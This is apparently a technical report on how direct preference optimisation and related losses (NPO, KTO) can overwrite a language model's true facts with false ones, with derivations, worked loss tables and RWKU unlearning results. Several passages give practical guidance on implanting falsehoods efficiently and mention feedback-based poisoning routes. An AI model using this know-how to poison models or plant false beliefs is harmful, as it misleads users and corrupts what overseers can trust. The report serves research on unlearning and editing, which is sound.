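# Direct Preference Optimisation as a Way to Give Language Models False Beliefs, and the Safety Concerns

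## Background on beliefs, preference pairs and fine-tuning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or a rule has marked one answer in each pair as better, and the training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. Developers mostly use DPO to make chat assistants more helpful, but the answer marked as better does not have to be true. For example, a developer could start with a model that correctly says the novelist Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine. The developer writes a few hundred questions about King's life, each with two answers, marks the answer with Boston as better and the one with Portland as worse, and trains the model on these pairs. If the training works, the model now says King was born in Boston.

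The King and Boston example is an illustration, but real outputs come close to it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct for *RWKU*, a benchmark for making models forget famous people, with made-up descriptions of a person as the preferred answers. Before training, the model correctly gave 1930 as the investor Warren Buffett's birth year. After training, it gave 1920 and went on to write a full sentence around the wrong date. The method did not always work, since the model named Pittsburgh as the businessman Mark Cuban's birthplace both before and after DPO. The wrong date for Buffett also does not show whether the model would reason from 1920 or drop it when first challenged.

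### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model is a probability distribution over next words (strictly, over tokens, which are words or pieces of words). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To generate text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The model has billions of numerical weights which, given the right prompt, yield a high probability for "Portland", so a developer can't simply look up an entry for King's birthplace and overwrite it. Changing the fact means adjusting those weights until a different answer gets the high probability, and the same weights are also used for every other subject.

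Pre-training first sets a language model's weights by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights slightly after each error. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began.

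Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate these examples. For each question, training raises the probability of an approved answer, token by token, without using any rejected answers.

Developers can fine-tune a model by updating every weight, which is called full fine-tuning, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With LoRA, a layer that multiplied its input by a matrix W now multiplies it by W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536 at rank 8, the setting Jin and colleagues used. This saving makes LoRA popular, but in the same experiments it removed less of the target knowledge than full fine-tuning and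 did less damage to everything else. A claim that DPO did or did not implant a falsehood is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the experimenters used.

### Preference pairs and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs somebody to write good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out that judging which of two answers is better is often easier, which is why researchers collect preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

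Before DPO, the usual way to learn from such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first ran SFT. They then showed people pairs of the model's answers and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data. This works, but it requires training several models and generating new answers throughout.

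Rafailov and colleagues showed that preference training doesn't need a separate reward model. The ratio between the probability a model assigns to an answer and the probability a frozen copy of it (the reference model) assigns to the same answer already defines a reward. DPO therefore trains directly on the preference pairs, using a simple classification loss that widens the gap in this reward between chosen and rejected answers. In their tests, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the standard reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. It was also far simpler to run, which largely explains why so many pipelines adopted it.

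*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as trading robustness for simplicity, because a separately trained reward model smooths over bad labels to some extent, and without one DPO is more likely to overfit a noisy dataset. This weakness matters for false beliefs because the DPO loss treats a pair in which the preferred response is false like any other pair.

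DPO now usually comes in the middle of a longer training sequence. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program that can check the answer teaches judgement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the training of the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, which went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in that order. Preference pairs can be labelled without people. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so the label records which model wrote the answer. The larger model is presumably right more often, but this rule does not check any particular pair for truth.

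A counterfactual pair is a preference pair whose chosen answer is false and whose rejected answer matches the model's existing belief. Jin and colleagues had the model write both answers. For the rejected answer, they told the model that it knew the person very well and asked for a short biography. For the chosen answer, they told it that it did not know the person at all and asked it to invent one. The model's existing belief may also be wrong. One supposedly factual biography of Stephen King, for example, dates his novel *Carrie* to 1973, a year too early.

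DPO appeared in 2023 as a way to match human preferences, and by June 2024 two groups had used it to change the facts a model had learned. Jin and colleagues overwrote a model's knowledge about a whole person. Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, changed single facts with a modified version. They chose DPO because its loss makes the new fact more likely and the old one less likely at the same time, and because the reference model limits how far the weights move. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, report that researchers who want models to forget things have increasingly turned to training on made-up substitutes, a trend they regard with some suspicion.

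### Editing, unlearning and kinds of claim

Those two uses from 2024 belong to fields with different aims. Knowledge editing means changing a specific fact that a trained model states while leaving the rest alone. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge, perhaps because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. An editor who wants the model to say King was born in Boston has failed if it answers "Chicago", or if it answers "Boston" only to one exact wording of the question. Somebody who wants the model to forget King's birthplace may not care which city it names, as long as it does not give the true answer, Portland, even when a user presses. A false answer can therefore be the goal in editing, whereas in unlearning it is a way to hide the true one.

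The claims differ too, and people easily confuse them. King's birth in Boston is a false claim about a real person, and the true claim appears many times in the pre-training data, so the new answer has to displace the true one. Rozner and colleagues use a similar example, which gives Milan as the birthplace of the footballer Lionel Messi, who comes from Rosario in Argentina.

A model has no existing beliefs to displace about an invented subject. TOFU, an earlier unlearning benchmark that Jin and colleagues describe, consists of questions and answers written by GPT-4 about 200 fictitious authors. Experimenters have to fine-tune a model on this material before it has anything to forget. That gives them good control over what the model has seen, but facts recently learnt from a single dataset may be much easier to forget than facts about a real celebrity such as Stephen King. Jin and colleagues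 chose real celebrities partly for that reason.

The remaining case is an outdated fact. A model trained only on text from before the World Cup in Qatar may answer "France", the 2018 winner, when a user asks who won it. Rozner and colleagues give the change from "France" to "Argentina" as a typical edit. Here the chosen answer is true and the rejected one is false, so the pair is not counterfactual, and most people would call the edit a correction.

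The same training can teach a model true or false claims. Rozner and colleagues evaluated one method on a set of recent facts and a set of counterfactual claims. The loss takes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but no label for whether the chosen answer is true. Any improvement in correcting models this way is therefore likely to make it easier to misinform them too.

### Stating a falsehood and believing it

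A model can stop stating the truth without stating any particular falsehood. Ye and colleagues distinguish three unlearning methods: suppression, refusal training and counterfactual training. Suppression lowers the probability of text about the target without specifying a replacement. Refusal training raises the probability of an answer such as "I don't know", while counterfactual training raises the probability of a substitute, such as Beijing for King's birthplace. DPO can be used for either refusal or counterfactual training, depending on which response the developer marks as chosen, and Ye and colleagues tested both uses.

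However, a method can have results it wasn't designed to produce. When Jin and colleagues suppressed a model's knowledge of Mark Cuban and had it fill in the Pennsylvania town where he was born, it answered "Indiana", which is also the name of a town in Pennsylvania. Nobody had trained the model to give that answer. Suppression had only made the correct answer less likely, so the model produced a different word.

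A model that states a falsehood does not necessarily believe it. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it half the time. They thought of preference training as selecting the desired behaviour from everything a model knows and can do. If that is right, training on counterfactual pairs might change only which behaviour is selected and leave the model's knowledge of Portland intact. But they were describing the method's purpose and did not test this idea on false pairs. An optimiser that can change every weight could change the model's knowledge as well.

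It is easy to get a model to state a claim it does not believe, even without training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B highly persuasive instructions asserting false claims, for instance that cakes normally bake at 450°F (rather than 350°F). The model then used such claims even in tasks only indirectly related to them. However, the Llama model often gave the claims up when a second model argued against them for a few rounds. Slocum and colleagues therefore judge belief by how far a claim spreads into other reasoning, how well it survives challenge, and how closely the model's internal processing of it resembles that of true statements.

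The rest of this report uses a similar working definition, under which a model believes a claim if it is disposed to answer, reason and act consistently as if the claim were true. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, and a single answer of "Boston" is weak evidence of it.

Sceptics such as the AI researcher Murray Shanahan would object to the word "belief", because they hold that a bare language model only predicts sequences and does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model that has to predict text about the world might likewise do better by representing which sentences are true. The reply seems sound, but it shows only that belief is possible, which is all Herrmann and Levinstein claim.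 They would look for evidence of belief inside the model, in a representation that is accurate and coherent, works the same way across subjects and guides the output. The working definition is laxer because it is based only on behaviour, so a model that pretended to hold a belief in every test would satisfy it.

According to another school, interpretationism, a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this idea to measure belief without endorsing the philosophy. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they gave the model 16 requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then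 checked whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers that had not been used to fit it. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of ranking accuracy where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower.

They also found that a model's apparent belief can shift as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to one conversation rather than to the whole model. For example, an assistant trained on counterfactual pairs about King's birthplace could answer "Boston" in a chat, but the same model could still be more likely to write "Portland" when continuing a newspaper profile of him.

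Smolin and Wilder studied judgements under uncertainty, and their result may not apply to settled facts such as a birthplace. It still suggests some caution about the word "belief" in this field. The DPO experiments by Jin, Rozner, Ye and their colleagues all used models of about eight billion parameters or fewer, which are small by the standards of 2026. A single underlying belief is likely to predict behaviour least well in small models.

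## How the DPO loss moves a model from a true answer to a false one

DPO acts only on the probabilities of answers, whatever the model believes. For each preference pair, the loss depends on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the model in training and the reference model. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Below, π(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model.

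### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues start from the aim of RLHF. With r(y) as the reward for answer y, that aim is:

maximise: average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over answers drawn from the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

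Some algebra turns this aim into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and another distribution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions match, so π_opt is the best possible model. π_opt gives each answer its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

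Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. DPO avoids the problem by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The remaining term, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is the implied reward. It is positive if the answer is more likely than under the reference model and negative if it is less likely.

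The final ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another as σ(difference in reward), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. Because only the difference counts, Z cancels, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this cancellation as the reason DPO can do without a separate reward model. Making the observed labels as probable as possible then gives the DPO loss:

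L = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

No step in this derivation depends on whether an answer is true. The reward is the function that best fits the labels, so if the labels favour Boston as Stephen King's birthplace, Boston gets the higher reward. The KL penalty doesn't depend on truth either, because it penalises every departure from the reference model, whether it introduces an error or corrects one.

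### The gradient and a worked example

Let m, the margin, be the difference between the two logarithms in the loss, so that L = −log σ(βm). The gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β σ(−βm) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, β σ(−βm), scales the update from each pair. It is largest when the implied rewards rank the pair the wrong way round, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's implied reward rises above the rejected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

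Suppose the reference model gives Portland, the true answer, a probability of 0.90 and Boston, the false one, 0.02, with the other 0.08 spread over all other answers. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and each answer is a single token. Before the first step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, as it would be for any other false answer.

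Now suppose training has brought the probability of each city to 0.46, so the model is equally likely to give the true answer and the false one. The odds of Boston against Portland have risen 45-fold. The logarithm of 45 is 3.81, and multiplying by β gives 0.381, for a loss of 0.521. The weight has only fallen from 0.050 to 0.041, so training still pushes the model toward the false answer almost as hard as before.

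The figure of 0.521 is one case of a general result. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that the chosen answer becomes as likely as the rejected one exactly when the loss on the pair reaches −log σ(βc), where c is the logarithm of the reference model's odds in favour of the rejected answer. They also calculate the result of perfect training when labellers disagree. If a share α of labellers prefer the chosen answer, the ideal model's odds in favour of that answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). In the example, if 55% of labellers preferred Boston, the ideal model would still favour Portland by about six to one, but at 70% it would favour Boston by about 106 to one.

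The labels in counterfactual pairs never disagree, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the probability ratio between Boston and Portland grows. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports an argument, used to support the rival method IPO, that DPO overfits such one-sided data and effectively ignores the KL penalty. In practice, how far the model moves then depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

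### When the false answer loses probability too

The loss depends on how the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed, not on their combined probability. If Portland's probability falls to 0.001 and Boston's falls to 0.01, Boston becomes ten times as likely as Portland and the loss drops to 0.434. But Boston's probability has halved, and a third answer, which nobody marked as better, now has nearly all the probability. The table compares this outcome with others and also gives the loss for SFT on the false answer alone, which is −log π(Boston).

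| State of the model | Portland | Boston | All others | DPO loss | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.693 | 3.91 |
| Cities equally likely | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.521 | 0.78 |
| Boston well ahead | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.434 | 0.11 |
| Both cities have fallen | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.434 | 4.61 |
| Portland has fallen further | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.295 | 4.61 |

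A model that answers "Boston" nine times in ten has the same DPO loss as one that does so once in a hundred, and the loss is even lower in the last row. Raising Boston's probability from 0.02 can add at most 3.9 to the margin, because a probability can't exceed one, but there is no limit to how much lowering Portland's probability can add.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen answer's probability, even as the loss decreases, likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example opposite in meaning. For a developer trying to implant the false answer "Boston", a shift to "Boston, Massachusetts" would be benign. A shift to "Chicago" would fail to implant the intended answer, although it would still hide the true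 one.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" describes simple experiments with one-token answers. Three small models were briefly fine-tuned on the chosen answers and then trained with DPO on a single randomly selected prompt. In every run, the probability of the chosen token fell by at least 0.21 at some point. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

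A language model calculates each token's score by comparing a context vector with that token's vector. Training shifts the context vector towards Boston's vector and away from Portland's. If those two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may match a third token's vector better than Boston's. Boston's probability can then fall. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which training can move the context vectors freely. If training could instead set each token's score separately, then for one-token answers the update would raise Boston's score and lower Portland's by the same amount, and Boston's probability would always increase.

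For longer answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score compares the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. It is the inner product of the two answers' summed vectors, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's summed vector. When models were trained on sets of 512 ordinary preference pairs with different scores, the chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

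Counterfactual pairs about a single fact look risky on this account, since "King was born in Boston" and "King was born in Portland" probably produce similar vectors. But given the failure of edit distance, a developer couldn't infer the risk from the one-word difference and would have to compute the score for the pairs at hand.

In the same paper, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Displacement cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant to raise it. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

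Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, reach a compatible conclusion by tracking how each training step changes the probabilities. Pushing one answer down moves probability mostly to whichever other answer was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect and prove it for a simple classifier. It is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely. With counterfactual pairs the effect is weaker at first, because the rejected answer is the one the model would normally give. But once training has pushed Portland down to 0.001, every further step pushes down an unlikely answer. If another Maine city such as Bangor, where King lived for many years, started with a higher probability than Boston, it could gain probability instead.

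Displacement seems rarely to correct itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model when a chosen answer loses probability, cut that share to 4.21%. *ACPO* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text, found that ordinary DPO ended with an implied reward of about +2 for chosen answers and −25 for rejected ones, so over nine tenths of the gap came from making the rejected answers less likely. Neither paper tested false facts, but the results suggest that DPO may be better at making "Portland" less likely than at making "Boston" more likely.

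### Beta, the reference model and rare falsehoods

In the derivation, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, it multiplies the margin, so with a larger β the weight falls to a given fraction of its starting value after a smaller change in the odds. With β at 0.1, the weight halves only when the odds of Boston against Portland have grown 59,049-fold, at which point Boston is about 1,300 times as likely as Portland. With β at 0.5, it halves after a ninefold change, when Portland is still five times as likely as Boston.

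This seems to favour a very small β for teaching falsehoods, but the weight is also proportional to β. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if β is too small, the model is free to move but gets almost no signal about which way to go. It recommends starting at 0.1 and trying values between 0.05 and 0.5. Some researchers divide the whole loss by β, which removes this problem, but a looser constraint can still do harm in other ways. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for two seven-billion-parameter models and found that weakening the constraint generally improved their chat answers, but only up to a point.

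The reference model sets the initial odds between the true and false answers, which training has to overturn, but a developer can change those odds beforehand. Where no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference. With counterfactual pairs, this step would train the model to imitate the false answers before DPO began. That might make DPO's task much easier, though Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the chosen answers of ordinary preference datasets hardly improved how models ranked the pairs.

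If the model instead gives the false answer a probability of one in a million, rather than 0.02, the loss still starts at 0.693 but has to fall to 0.226, not 0.521, before the false answer is as likely as Portland. Much of the early progress is invisible to a user. If training makes the false answer a hundred times as likely and leaves Portland at 0.90, the loss drops to 0.489, which is below the 0.521 needed in the Boston example, but Portland is still 9,000 times as likely as the false answer. Long false answers have a similar problem, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and a few surprising words can make it tiny.

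Chen and colleagues ran DPO on three models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, using human judgements of assistant answers. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs in which the reference model favoured the rejected answer. A counterfactual pair starts out in that group almost by definition, because its rejected answer is the true one. The figure probably exaggerates how hard it is to implant a short false fact, because the hard pairs in their data were much longer than the easy ones, and a developer who cares only about the falsehood can keep training well past the point at which an ordinary developer would stop.

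The comments on a LessWrong post, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, also contain some informal evidence. One of the post's authors had tried without success to make Qwen3-30B talk like a pirate, using pirate speech as the chosen answers and normal speech as the rejected ones. Longer training, a higher learning rate and a variant of DPO designed to prevent displacement were not enough. Lowering β helped most, but the model still spoke like a pirate only inconsistently, and it sometimes answered with only long strings of brackets and asterisks.

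A second commenter reproduced the failure on the same model, then added an instruction to play a fictional character to every prompt, in both training and testing. With this change, Qwen3-235B answered like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. The commenter's explanation was that DPO works only if the desired behaviour is already close enough to what the model would do, and that role-play brings pirate speech closer. That fits the arithmetic above. But the successful run also used a larger model, and pirate speech affects every word of an answer, unlike a single false fact. If the explanation also holds for facts, a false birthplace should be easier to teach if it is a plausible American city than if it is Ulaanbaatar.

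### Supervised fine-tuning, NPO and KTO

SFT on the false answer alone avoids displacement on the training prompts. In the table, the SFT loss falls only when Boston becomes more likely, and it rises to 4.61 when both cities become unlikely. A falsehood that the model rarely produces is also easier to train in with SFT than with DPO, because the SFT loss starts high and training keeps raising the answer's probability until the model produces it. However, SFT does not specifically penalise the true answer. Once Boston has reached 0.90, the SFT loss is 0.11 whether Portland holds most of the remaining probability or none of it, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as Portland becomes less likely.

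SFT also teaches the model to imitate everything else about the text, including its style. The LessWrong author reported that SFT on another model's answers often damaged mathematical ability and that DPO did not, probably because both answers in a pair shared the other model's style, so the effects of that style cancelled out. However, DPO could instil a narrower range of behaviours than SFT.

Developers can add an SFT term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss. In the example, the move to 0.001 and 0.01 lowers the DPO loss by 0.26 but raises the SFT loss by 0.69, so with equal weights the total loss rises and training does not favour the move. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained with such a term and found little of the usual decline in the chosen answers' probability, although it had no comparison run without the term. The combined loss looks better suited than plain DPO to implanting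 a false fact.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) goes the other way and keeps only the rejected answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for unlearning by deleting the chosen answer from the DPO loss:

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ( −β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

Gradient ascent, the main alternative to negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and gives that text the same weight however unlikely it has become. NPO reduces the weight as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, so the model deteriorates more slowly. As β approaches zero, this difference disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

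Like other forms of suppression, NPO specifies no replacement answer, but the model can still produce a fluent falsehood. Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a geology writer born in Karachi, one of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. The correct answer was Hina Ameen. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the fragment "narr", but after NPO it answered in a complete sentence that the author was Adeel Ahmed Riaz. (Both methods included an extra term to preserve other knowledge.) Nobody had chosen that name, so NPO is of little use for implanting a particular claim.

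Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers that somebody has rated as desirable or undesirable, which is the form of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user and so also a possible route for attacks through feedback. For a desirable answer, the loss is

L_KTO = λ − λ σ( β (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z) )

For an undesirable answer, the two terms inside the inner bracket swap places. λ sets how much each kind of rating counts, and z estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. An answer therefore has to gain more than this drift before the loss improves much. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

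KTO also differs from DPO in that it doesn't give the most weight to the examples the model gets badly wrong. It gives an example less weight as its implied reward becomes extreme in either direction, so training largely ignores a "desirable" answer that the model has come to treat as very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as some protection against wrong labels, but it depends on the rest of the data. Every implied reward is zero at the start of training, so a rare falsehood counts as much as any other example until other examples push its implied reward down.

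"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that when labels conflict, the ideal DPO model can still favour the minority's answer if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. A KTO update with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's answer. The paper presents this as an advantage of KTO, and it usually is when the labels are honest. But if 55% of the labels favoured the false answer, Boston, and the reference model strongly favoured Portland, the ideal DPO model would still answer "Portland", while KTO would keep pushing the model towards Boston.

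## The RWKU experiment on replacing what a model knows about a person

Jin and colleagues compared methods on the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning (RWKU) benchmark in 2024. Of these, DPO on counterfactual pairs is the clearest early attempt to replace a model's knowledge of a person with fiction. The benchmark supplies only the person's name, a short description and the model. Earlier benchmarks usually also supplied texts to forget, which Jin and colleagues considered unrealistic. Handing over private text for training could leak it again, and nobody can find every page from which a model learnt a fact such as Stephen King's birthplace.

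The RWKU researchers chose their targets from a public ranking of the most famous people of all time, keeping the 200 whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. They also checked that existing models knew these people. Llama 3 8B, for example, reproduced passages about them more accurately than passages from obscure or very recent Wikipedia pages.

### Two biographies of the same person

No texts were supplied, so the model wrote both biographies in each pair, one recalled and one invented. Both prompts began with the same one-sentence introduction to the person. A sample introduction for Stephen King describes him as an American author known as the "King of Horror", so an invented biography of him probably still described a horror writer, but with a different life.

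The paper prints two of the recalled biographies of King. Both correctly give his birthplace as Portland and his birth date as September 21, 1947, although one opens with "That game is afoot!" and the other stops mid-sentence. The paper prints none of the invented biographies, but Jin and colleagues released the training pairs.

The two biographies in a pair differ in dozens of places, and perhaps in tone and length too, and the DPO loss doesn't single out the birthplace. The invented biographies can also contradict each other because, as Ye and colleagues point out, the model made each one up independently. One could have King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. The recalled biographies mostly repeat the same true facts. Across the whole dataset, training therefore pushes consistently against Portland but not consistently towards any other city.

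In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues trained the model to forget one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. Each run went through the data three times. For each method, they searched for a learning rate between 10^−8 and 10^−5, and they typically set it ten times higher for LoRA. Their LoRA runs adjusted only the query and value matrices in the model's attention layers. The paper's list of settings gives no value for β. Every experiment used a fixed random seed, and the results have no error bars.

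### What the probes measure

GPT-4 wrote test questions from each person's Wikipedia page. Jin and colleagues kept only those that Llama 3 8B could already answer, then checked the format by hand. This left 13,131 probes about the 200 people:

- 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill, such as the name of the town in Maine where King was born
- 2,879 ordinary questions, such as which pseudonym King has used
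- 6,984 adversarial probes, which try to coax out an answer that the model might otherwise withhold

The adversarial probes come in nine types. Some add "Sure, here is the answer:" after the question, some offer multiple choices or switch to Spanish, and others describe the person and ask for the name. A few are about the wrong person. In two of the sample probes that Jin and colleagues print for King, the correct answer is William Golding, because *Lord of the Flies* influenced King. A method that removed the model's knowledge of King but not of Golding would score worse on these probes.

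Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring facts, which a precise method would leave intact. If the target is King, the model should stop naming him as the author of *The Shining* but still correctly name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues found these facts by following links from each person's Wikipedia page.

The score on all these probes is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. It ignores meaning. For example, one probe asked for the name of the singer Taylor Swift's old school. After NPO training, the model named the school but wrote that the actor Taylor Lautner had attended it. This answer contains every word needed for full marks. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of 360 answers and found that the two agreed poorly.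 When they used a language model to score RWKU answers instead, the ranking of the unlearning methods changed.

Jin and colleagues also ran standard tests of general ability. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and Big-Bench Hard tests reasoning. In TriviaQA, the model answers factual questions in free text. In TruthfulQA, it must pick the true answer from options that include popular misconceptions.

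### Results for one person at a time

The table gives the main results for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. A successful method would lower the score in the first column of numbers and leave the others unchanged.

| Model and training | Target person | Neighbouring facts | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
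| Llama 3, DPO, full | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3, DPO, LoRA | 69.5 | 85.6 | 55.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent, full | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3, NPO, full | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3, refusal training, full | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 | 34.9 |
| Phi-3, before training | 51.8 | 58.3 | 15.1 | 46.4 |
| Phi-3, DPO, full | 26.6 | 40.1 | 15.1 | 45.1 |
| Phi-3, DPO, LoRA | 50.3 | 57.7 | 15.3 | 46.5 |
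| Phi-3, gradient ascent, full | 21.6 | 50.2 | 15.4 | 46.6 |
| Phi-3, NPO, full | 23.8 | 51.3 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Phi-3, refusal training, full | 51.7 | 58.8 | 15.4 | 47.5 |

Full fine-tuning with DPO roughly halved what Llama 3 could recall about the target. The drop was similar in every format, at 40 points for blanks, 38 for questions and 36 for adversarial probes, even though the training texts were biographies rather than questions. Refusal training, which used questions, cut the score on questions from 76.4 to 13.4 but the score on blanks only from 85.9 to 72.7.

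But DPO also reduced neighbouring knowledge by 35.5 points, almost as much as it reduced knowledge of the target. Gradient ascent reached the same target score and lost only 11.7 points on the neighbouring facts. NPO made the model forget more about the target than DPO did, yet preserved more of the neighbouring facts. NPO trains on the recalled biographies and leaves out the invented ones, so the inventions seem to have added damage without improving forgetting. The comparison isn't perfect, since each method had its own learning rate, but Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between DPO and NPO when they tested Llama 3 on the same benchmark in 2026.

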